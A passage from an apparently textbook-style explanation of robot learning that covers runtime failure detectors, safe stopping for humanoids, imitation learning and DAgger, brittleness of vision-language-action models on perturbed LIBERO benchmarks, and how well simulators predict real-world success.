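A wrong explanation can still lead to the right action, as it did uphill. Kumar and colleagues argue that their eight numbers don't have to be correct as long as they produce suitable behaviour. This may be why ANYmal could cross mud after training only on rigid ground, since a robot needs to lift its foot higher whether the foot is stuck in mud or caught on a step.

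Adaptation doesn't always work. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-legged robot that had a memory and had learned from a teacher. It failed every trial with a 15 kg load, about 80% of its own weight, and every trial on an oiled floor. Both conditions were outside the range it had trained on. The four-legged robot that crossed the oily plastic had trained with friction coefficients as low as 0.05. That training and having four legs probably both helped.

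The researchers then collected about half an hour of real data in each condition. They used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics and trained the policy further inside that model. The success rate rose to 80% with the load and 100% on the oil. The robot can't collect data and retrain between two steps, so it first has to detect that its usual way of adapting isn't working.

### How can a robot tell that something is wrong?

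On the sloping table, a robot would estimate μ as 0.4 from the uphill push and 0.2 from the downhill push. No single value fits both pushes, so a robot that compared the estimates could conclude that friction wasn't the explanation. Most monitors for learned policies rely on less direct signs.

One sign that an input is unfamiliar is low confidence from the model itself, but Sinha and colleagues note that image classifiers are often confidently wrong about such inputs. Another sign is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately for the same job. Its members tend to give the same answer where the training data determined it and different answers elsewhere. But if they all learned the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answer.

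A monitor can also measure how far a new input is from the training data, usually by comparing a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. This detects strange images, but it would miss the camera that swaps left and right, because each of its images looks normal.

An unusual input also isn't necessarily dangerous. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed. This is less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree, even if the bird is more unusual. They argue that a monitor should therefore predict whether the whole robot will fail, based partly on how the rest of the system uses the faulty output. Occasionally failing to detect an obstacle may be harmless, but failing several times in a row at high speed may leave the robot no time to turn.

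The argument matters more for general-purpose robots, which constantly meet new things. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, whose success rates can drop from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones. It is a small network that reads the robot model's internal features and outputs a danger score. It learned from successful and failed attempts at some tasks, and the researchers then tested it on others. The table shows how often a failed attempt got a higher score than a successful one, where 50% is guessing:

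| Warning sign | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the chosen action | 55.8% | 61.6% |
| Differences among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Distance from past successes compared with past failures | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Danger score from the small network | 81.4% | 78.0% |

These are averages over four simulated settings, except in the first row, which covers only two. Distance works about as well as the trained detector on familiar tasks, but its performance drops more on new ones, as one would expect if it partly measures novelty.

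### False alarms and late warnings

A detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets one from past successes. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest danger score from each of 99 successful attempts and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. The highest score from a new successful attempt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

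*SAFE* uses a version whose threshold changes during the attempt. Either way, the guaranteed false-alarm rate holds only if new successes resemble the old ones. A distribution shift can break that assumption, so the guarantee is least reliable in the situations where engineers want the detector.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared failure detectors on a real robot. One part of the paper's own system judges the current camera image, and the other predicts how risky the scene will look after the robot's next planned movements. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 50%.

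| Detector | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (inconsistent plans) | 61.3% | 72.1% | 54.6% |
| LogpZO (unfamiliar inputs) | 65.0% | 89.3% | 63.2% |
| FIPER (unfamiliar inputs and uncertain actions) | 51.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| SAFE | 68.8% | 89.2% | 68.1% |
| ReAP | 71.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

ReAP came first or tied for first on every task, though its developers ran the comparison. The other methods' results vary so much between tasks that a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another. FIPER, which *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduced, needs no examples of failure, but it did no better than guessing on the cloth-folding task.

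A failure detector that is 80% accurate can be useful on an unreliable robot but a nuisance on a reliable one, where most of its alarms may be false. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly stops 20% of successful attempts. If the robot fails in 25 of 100 attempts, 20 alarms will be right and 15 wrong. If it fails in only 2 of 100, more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

A correct alarm can also come too late. In one simulated test, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed attempt, counting missed failures as 100%. ReAP had an accuracy of 77%, and its first alarm came on average 33% of the way through. In another test, a method based on uncertain actions raised alarms 16% of the way through, but its accuracy was 53%, so the early alarms were of little use. In the real tests, ReAP's alarms did not change what the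 robot did, so those tests don't show how many failures the alarms could have prevented.

A confident misreading may be especially hard to detect from the robot's actions, because a policy can plan consistently for the wrong thing. *Sentinel*, a monitor in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks for inconsistent plans and also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. If a robot steadily polishes the wrong pan, only the second check is likely to detect the error.

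### What should the robot do after a warning?

The mildest response is to slow down or try a small test, such as a short push of the puck. The robot can also try again, switch to a policy trained for recovery, or leave an unfamiliar object alone and ask a person. Each option works only if certain conditions hold at that moment. According to *Physical AI*, engineers can rank the options in a *fallback ladder* and have the robot use the best one that doesn't depend on the failed part. The robot also needs a safe way to wait if a person takes too long to answer.

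Stopping is usually the obvious last resort for an arm bolted to a table, though an arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. A drone can't stop in the air by switching off its motors, and Sinha and colleagues point out that landing may put it on a busy road. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall on somebody.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains why this is a problem for safety certification. A conventional machine that has stopped stays safe without energy or computation. A humanoid has to keep balancing, so its safe state depends on a control policy that can itself fail, perhaps for the same reason the robot stopped. The paper concludes that nobody can yet justify claiming the highest safety ratings for a complete humanoid.

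One response is to predict in advance whether a stop would succeed. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) frames the question as whether a given emergency-stop policy can bring the robot safely to rest from its current state. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a damped fall, which the robot switches to if two estimators indicate that it can no longer come to a stable stand.

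In simulation, this system successfully stopped a Unitree G1 humanoid from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions unlike those in its training. Its false-positive rate, presumably how often it judged a stop possible when it wasn't, was 3.89%. A real floor could still be more slippery than any in the simulator, and the robot might then misjudge whether it can stop.

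## Does training on real-world recordings remove the problem?

A robot that learns from recordings of its own real camera and motors can't pick up a wrong friction value from a simulator. In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task, often steering the robot remotely, and the robot records its sensor readings and the person's commands at every step. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, trains a network to predict the person's action from the sensor readings, so nobody has to build a simulator or define a reward.

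But the recordings cover only the situations the person got into, and someone who is good at a task rarely gets into awkward ones. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van in the 1980s, noticed that their human driver never strayed far from the path, so the recordings didn't show how to get back to it. A robot that learns to lift a pan has the same problem if the gripper was always centred on the handle in the demonstrations. If the gripper arrives 1 cm to the left, the camera image differs slightly from any in the recordings, and the next action is likely to be a little worse. The gripper may then be 2 cm off, where the recordings offer even less guidance.

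### How fast can small errors grow?

Ross and Bagnell worked out the worst case in 2010. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations in the demonstrations. Until its first mistake, the policy is in situations that the demonstrator also reaches. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is therefore at most *T*ε, the sum of the chances at all *T* steps. In the worst case, every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. Each of the *T* steps then adds at most *T*ε to the expected cost, so

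$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *C* is the expected total cost, π is the policy and π\* is the demonstrator.

For *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, *T*²ε is 100. That is also the highest possible cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the chance of a first mistake is exactly 1% at every step, the expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big) \approx 37$$

The policy would lose only 1 step on average if each mistake affected just the step where it happened. The worst-case loss is about 0.5 steps in a 10-step task, but it can be about 70 times as large in a task 10 times as long.

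The simulation lemma also contains the square of a task's effective length, but it applies when the dynamics differ between training and deployment. Here the kitchen is the same in both, and the policy's own mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

### Recording corrections as well as demonstrations

Recording more good demonstrations may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to steer a kart around a video game track that floats in space. With behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

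Their solution is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot, mistakes included.
3. For every situation that the policy reached, the expert gives the action that they would have taken there.
4. The program adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything. It then returns to step 2.

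With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further away. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but they then learned from the expert's answers how to get out.

The improved bound depends on how much harm one mistake does. Suppose the policy controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the policy's. If the two differ, the expected total cost rises by at most some number *u*. The handover moves *T* times before the policy controls the whole task, which gives

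$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

ε is now the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches through its own actions. If the expert can always make up for a mistake with 3 extra steps, *u* is 3, and the bound for *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01 is 3 instead of 100. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when the robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as 100, and the bound is then no better than before.

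DAgger achieves a cost of this order only under further conditions. Some policy of the chosen type must do well on all the situations collected, including the messy ones, so ε may be higher than on the clean demonstrations. The proof also requires the training problem to be strongly convex, a mathematical property that deep networks generally lack. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, though the kart needed far fewer.

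Teacher-student training works the same way, except that the expert is a simulated teacher whose answers take almost no effort to get. On a real robot, a person has to supply the answers, and someone has to let a partly trained policy move the arm.

### What happens when a familiar scene changes?

Vision-language-action models learn from far more recordings than the kart did, and many score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore score well by repeating the movements it learned.

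The models OpenVLA, π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub> each made 50 attempts per task. When the objects were moved or the task was changed, success rates fell to nearly zero, although π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks with moved objects. The training and test scenes came from the same simulator, so the reality gap did not contribute to these failures.

The models' failures suggest that they had memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped at the air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. One model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

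Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table shows three of them:

| Change to the scene | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Main camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
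| Different lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Different background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

A new starting pose is a simple example of a situation missing from the demonstrations, and it lowered performance more than almost any other change. Some of the camera changes were large, up to twice the original distance, so part of the drop they caused is less surprising. A wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT because it moves with the gripper and still shows the object up close when the main camera's view changes.

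The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because a model that ignores the instruction isn't affected by its wording. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and models tended to pick up the original object.

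### Do newer models do better?

Newer models often handle changes in appearance better. The best of the 2025 models succeeded on 69.6% of the LIBERO-Plus variants without training on varied scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% over all 10,030 variants for a model that scores 96.8% on the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% and *Beyond Which* (2026) 88.2%. However, *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% for a model that does worst with changes in lighting and background, which OpenVLA-OFT handled best.

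Camera position may be one of the easier problems to solve. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) describes a model designed to work with different camera arrangements. In tests on another simulated benchmark, new camera positions lowered its success rate by 0.8 points, compared with 16 points for π<sub>0.5</sub>.

Models still struggle much more when the objects are moved or the task changes. The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeds in 98.4% of ordinary LIBERO trials, but in only 8.8% when the objects start elsewhere and 5.0% when the task changes. Overall scores can hide this. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, because the overall score also counts changes that leave the layout and the task alone. The overall 62.2% that *Beyond Which* reports on LIBERO-PRO is therefore hard to interpret.

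Systems that reason about the scene before they act can do better. The reasoning model that Tang and colleagues trained handled new instructions in familiar scenes far better than π<sub>0.5</sub>, although it averaged only 74.4% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses a recorded demonstration to find out how to do a step, then locates each object in its own camera images. It solved 115 of 120 LIBERO-Plus variants, a small sample of the full benchmark, and showed no particular weakness in that sample.

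More varied demonstrations also help. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 successful attempts in altered scenes, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, the score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same program generated both the training scenes and the tests, so the training might help less with other kinds of change. *RageVLA* places every object at random during training and uses no layouts from LIBERO-PRO. It reports the best LIBERO-PRO results of any vision-language-action model, with a fairly small network of 0.21 billion parameters.

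### Why doesn't a million recordings prevent shortcuts?

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of over a million episodes recorded on real robots in many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* reports a test of three models trained on it. When asked to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three reached for a can of Coke instead. The spoon task came from one part of the collection and the Coke task from another.

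The researchers' explanation is that each laboratory recorded a few tasks in a few places, so the look of a scene reveals which laboratory it came from and therefore which tasks are likely. They measure this by how much one feature of a recording reveals about another. Let *u* now stand for the task and *v* for something irrelevant to it, such as the camera's viewpoint. If a collection has two equally large parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and *u* and *v* are independent within each part, then

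$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{H + 4}$$

*Ī* ranges from 0, when the viewpoint gives no information about the task, to 1, when it determines the task. *H* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two parts, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each part, *H* is 0 and *Ī* is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each part, *H* is 8 and *Ī* falls to a third. *Ī* stays above 0 because the viewpoint still shows which part of the collection a recording belongs to.

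A test on a real robot arm shows how a few well-chosen recordings can help. The researchers trained π<sub>0</sub> further on recordings of one object from one viewpoint and another object from a second viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. The model often reached for the object it associated with the viewpoint, regardless of the instruction, and succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, it stopped making this mistake and succeeded 75% of the time. Using an image generator to show each original object from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55%.

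More variety in the training data can also make a model perform worse. In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. A smaller model's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint alone was now enough to identify the task.

### Are real demonstrations better than simulated ones?

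A robot can also imitate demonstrations that a program generates in a simulator. These are easier to vary, but they reintroduce the reality gap. In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated demonstrations in which the robot grasps the right part of an object, such as the body of a mug when the handle has to go on a hook. They trained five kinds of policy on this data alone and tested them on a real arm, with 10 trials on each of four tasks.

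The best policy, a version of π<sub>0.5</sub>, succeeded in 10 of the 40 trials, or 25%. It put a banana on a plate in 4 of 10 trials but hung a mug on a rack in only 1. With 40 trials, the true real-world success rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 40%. In simulation, π<sub>0.5</sub> averaged 64% on the same four tasks. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on real demonstrations of these tasks, so the result shows a large performance gap but not whether training on real data would have worked better.

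Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, made that comparison with a Unitree G1 humanoid. They built a simulated copy of a room from smartphone images, and a person steered the simulated robot through each of three tasks 15 times. A program then adapted these demonstrations to other positions and kept the attempts that succeeded in the simulator. The researchers trained the same pretrained robot model, GR00T N1.7, on different sets of demonstrations and tested each version 20 times per task on the real robot:

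| Demonstrations per task | Banana into a basket | Hat onto a cabinet | Basket onto a stool | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 66.7% |

Equal numbers of real and simulated demonstrations gave similar results, though 60 trials each are too few to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points. The advantage of 800 simulated demonstrations over 100 real ones is probably not due to chance.

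The difference was larger when the robot or the objects started in other places, or when the robot had to handle a different object. Across 100 trials, the policy with 800 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the policy with 100 real demonstrations. But only the simulated demonstrations for this test included the new arrangements. The result shows the value of more and broader data, and real demonstrations in the same arrangements might have worked just as well.

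Such recordings would have taken a long time. Collecting 50 successful demonstrations of each of the three tasks took about 4 hours in total on the real robot and 2.4 hours in simulation. Building the simulated room and objects took about 7 more hours and cost $23. At these rates, 100 demonstrations per task would take about 8 hours on the real robot and 12 in simulation, including the building time, while 800 would take about 65 hours on the real robot and 45 in simulation. Simulation becomes faster at just over 200 demonstrations per task, even without counting the time to set up the real robot. Most of the simulation hours are computer time, whereas a person has to steer the real robot throughout.

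The best argument for real recordings is that the physical contact in them is accurate. Carrying a banana, a hat or a basket doesn't require precise forces, so a simulator's errors may do little harm. For a task like hammering a nail, a thousand simulated demonstrations with the wrong friction would all contain the same error. Simulated data has the advantage when the main difficulty is that an object, such as a pan, could be anywhere in the kitchen. In *AffordSim*'s banana task, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 1 of 10 real trials when the objects' positions were fixed in training, and in 5 of 10 when they varied over 20 cm.

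### Can engineers combine the two?

In *co-training*, a policy learns from real and simulated demonstrations together. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the policy's average errors on simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the chance that a training example comes from the simulator. Pooling 800 simulated demonstrations with 100 real ones of the same length gives an α of about 0.89. Engineers can choose a lower value so that the simulated data doesn't drown out the real data.

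*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) trained a robot arm and a humanoid on both real and simulated data. Adding the simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even when the simulation differed noticeably from reality.

Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Adding 800 simulated demonstrations per task to the 100 real ones raised the mean success rate from 46.7% to 53.3%, but training on the simulated demonstrations alone gave 66.7%. The difference between 53.3% and 66.7% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 60 trials. Both studies found that simulated data can improve a policy trained on a few real demonstrations. The humanoid results also raise the possibility that adding real data can make a policy trained in simulation worse.

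A smaller experiment suggests how that could happen. The researchers used 25 simulated demonstrations with a banana in the upper part of a table and 25 real ones with it in the lower part. In real trials with the banana in the upper part, a policy trained only on the simulated set picked and placed it in 4 of 5 attempts, while a policy trained on both sets succeeded in only 2 of 5. Every real image in the combined data showed the banana in the lower part, so the second policy may have learned to infer the banana's position from whether the image looked real.

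The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot, moving the objects by hand to match. They replaced the simulated images with real ones but kept the simulated actions. The policy trained on this data succeeded in 5 of 5 trials in each part of the table. Five trials are very few, but the result suggests that the simulated images caused the problem and the simulated actions were good enough.

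## Does success in a simulated test predict success in reality?

Engineers often test a policy in a simulator, even if it learned from real recordings, because real tests are slow and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. But the simulated scores can be misleading. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several vision-language-action models on the simulated benchmark LIBERO and on a real robot arm. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their performance on the real arm ranged from good to poor.

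A simulated test can accurately predict how often a policy will succeed in reality, so that a policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts also succeeds in about 90% of real ones. Someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough for a kitchen needs that accuracy. A test can also rank several policies correctly even if all its scores are too low, which is enough for an engineer who only has to pick the best one.

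### Measuring the agreement

Suppose engineers test four policies on a real robot and in two simulators, X and Y:

| Policy | Success in reality | Success in simulator X | Success in simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 5% |

X's scores are off by 25 points on average, and Y's by only 10. But engineers who relied on X would choose policy A, the best one, while those who relied on Y would choose B, which fails twice as often as A in reality.

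The usual measure of agreement is the *Pearson correlation*:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\;\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the real score of policy *i*, *S<sub>i</sub>* is its simulated score, and the bars mark averages. The correlation is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Simulator X halves every score, so its correlation is exactly 1. For Y, both averages are 50, which gives

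$$r=\frac{30\cdot 20+10\cdot 30+0\cdot(-5)+(-40)(-45)}{\sqrt{2600\cdot 3350}}\approx 0.91$$

The correlation is high even though the simulator picks the wrong policy, mostly because policy D is so bad that its poor performance would show up in any simulator. Without D, the correlation falls to 0.54.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that the correlation depends heavily on how widely the policies' real scores vary. It also penalises a simulator that gets the order right if the scores don't lie on a straight line. They therefore proposed a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation*:

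$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each of the *N* policies, the formula takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any policy it is wrongly ordered with, then averages these differences. Simulator X makes no such mistakes, so its MMRV is 0. Simulator Y swaps A and B, whose real scores differ by 20 points, so its MMRV is (20 + 20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 10 points, or 0.10. Swapping two almost equally good policies would hardly raise the MMRV, which makes sense because choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

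### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how closely simulated results matched real ones for a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given point in a room. They scanned a real laboratory with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They ran nine policies, all trained in simulation, over the same routes in the laboratory and the simulator. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

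With the settings from a 2019 competition, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates in reality varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. One reason was that the policies had learned to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit one. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so a robot that slid around a corner could get credit for a route shorter than the shortest possible one.

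The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning off both the sliding and the random error gave the best agreement:

| Measure | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for a score that also rewards short routes | 0.603 | 0.875 |
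| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The improvement may be partly luck, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and real runs, which risks a version of the simulation optimisation bias. Oddly, the best simulated robot moved perfectly, which no real robot does. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the random error was wrong.

The new settings also underestimated some policies. One policy trained with sliding got a route score of 0.80 in the competition's simulator, 0.44 in the retuned one and 0.58 in reality. Later navigation work, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), also turned sliding off.

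### Tests for robot arms

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving between cardboard boxes. SIMPLER, by Li, Hsu and colleagues, was an early attempt at simulated tests for arms that learned from real recordings. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until it closely followed recorded movements, rather than trying to copy each scene exactly. For six policies on one type of robot, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the policies by how well they predicted the actions in held-back demonstrations was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.308.

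SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that the researchers had not yet tested for on a real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the arm's colours. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than another policy's. But SIMPLER can be badly wrong about a particular policy. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that was good at putting an aubergine in a real sink but did very poorly at the same task in SIMPLER.

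In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared SIMPLER with two other simulators, using five newer models. The tests changed the scene's appearance, the objects, their positions or the wording of the instruction.

| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 | Moved objects |
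| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 | Moved objects (new objects not tested) |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 | New objects |

On the real robot, new objects were the most damaging change, as in REALM. An engineer who relied on VLA-Arena might collect more data with moved objects, even though new objects were the bigger problem for the policy.

SIMPLER's correlation was less than half the original figure, so a correlation measured on one set of policies and tasks may not apply to another. The correlation can also depend on what the test changes. VLA-Arena ranked all five models correctly when the instructions changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the scene's appearance changed. These comparisons are rough because each combination of model, task and change had only five real attempts. Each real score came from about 45 attempts, so two models less than 20 points apart could easily swap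 ranks by chance.

### May engineers tune the policy to the simulator first?

A policy that learned from real images may do badly in a simulator just because its images look slightly different. Engineers can reduce this problem by briefly training the policy on simulated demonstrations before the test. In the June study, ten demonstrations per task raised REALM's average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. With twenty, REALM became worse than before at showing which changes harm the models most. The researchers suspect the models had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

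*PolaRiS* relies on such tuning. It reconstructs a scene from a short video as many small coloured discs, which together look realistic from any angle, and uses a conventional physics engine to simulate contacts. The researchers tuned each model for 1,000 training steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations. The scenes and tasks in the demonstrations were different from those in the test, so the tuning didn't teach the models the test tasks. The average correlation was then about 0.9, and the lowest in any of six scenes was 0.81. Without tuning, the correlation was too low to rank the models accurately, and longer tuning also lowered it.

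*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models as they are. Its system also builds scenes from video, and over seven tasks the simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. But the simulated rates could be far from the real ones. When the task was to open a drawer, put a marker in it and close it, three models succeeded in 48%, 60% and 32% of real attempts but in only 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation for this task was still 0.915.

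Three of the seven tasks had only three models each. With so few, unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.9 by chance about one time in seven. But all seven correlations were at least 0.81, so the overall result is unlikely to be luck.

In a long task, one difficult step can hide how well a model does the others. When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulated attempts with the drawer already open, the three scores rose to 52%, 76% and 36%, much closer to the scores on the real robot. But the real robot still had to open the drawer, so the two tests no longer measured the same thing.

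Ranawaka and colleagues also rebuilt their scenes in *PolaRiS* and tested the same models there without tuning them. The average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than in *SimFoundry*, and on one task every model scored zero. This is a fair test of *PolaRiS* on untuned models, where Jain and colleagues had already found that it doesn't work well, but not of *PolaRiS* as its developers use it. Ranawaka and colleagues tried one tuned model, which succeeded more often, but left it out of the comparison.

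Whether to tune the model on simulator data before testing it depends on the purpose of the test. Tuning removes failures caused only by the simulator's appearance, so it can make a ranking more accurate. But the tuned model differs slightly from the one that will run on the robot, and tuning could hide a real weakness. Testing the original model avoids both problems but requires a simulator realistic enough for a model that wasn't trained on its data.

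### A very close match

Simulated and real scores match much more closely in *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on seven tasks with a robot that has two five-fingered hands. The success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

However, they trained two separate copies of each model. They trained one on real demonstrations and tested it on the robot, and trained the other on simulated demonstrations and tested it in the simulator. The result suggests that models that learn these tasks well from real data also learn them well from simulated data. It doesn't show how well a policy trained in the simulator would do on the robot.

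The match is also closer than even a perfect simulator should produce. Each real success rate comes from 20 attempts, so for the three stronger models, chance alone should make the measured rates differ from the true ones by 8 or 9 points on average. Yet the real and simulated rates differ by only about 2.5 points. Such close agreement would be extremely unlikely if the attempts were independent, so something besides the simulator's accuracy probably contributed.

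*R2S-Eval* also ranks policies by having a vision-language model compare videos of their attempts. Unlike a success rate, this can distinguish a robot that lifts a cup smoothly from one that succeeds only on its second try. The model's preferences matched people's for about 92% of the pairs of simulator videos.

### Simulators that predict video

A *learned video simulator* is a neural network that predicts the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions. It doesn't calculate forces or contacts. A test starts with one image of the scene. The policy chooses an action, the network predicts what the camera would then show, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action.

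Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a simulator on recordings of a two-armed robot. It compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, predicts the next grid and turns that back into an image. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors can build up. The researchers added a little noise to the earlier images during training to make the network less sensitive to its own errors. The simulator can run for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card.

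Wang, Syed and colleagues report a strong correlation between success in their simulator and success in reality. The tasks included arranging ropes and sweeping up piles of small objects, which are difficult to simulate with hand-written physics.

A video simulator's mistakes can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose the gripper closes 1 cm to the side of a pan's handle. In most of the recordings where a gripper closed near a handle, the pan then rose. The network may therefore predict an image of the pan rising, and a grasp that would have missed is counted as successful. A physics simulator may have the wrong friction, but it keeps track of where the pan is and normally won't lift it unless something touches it. Training on recordings of failed grasps should make this mistake less common.

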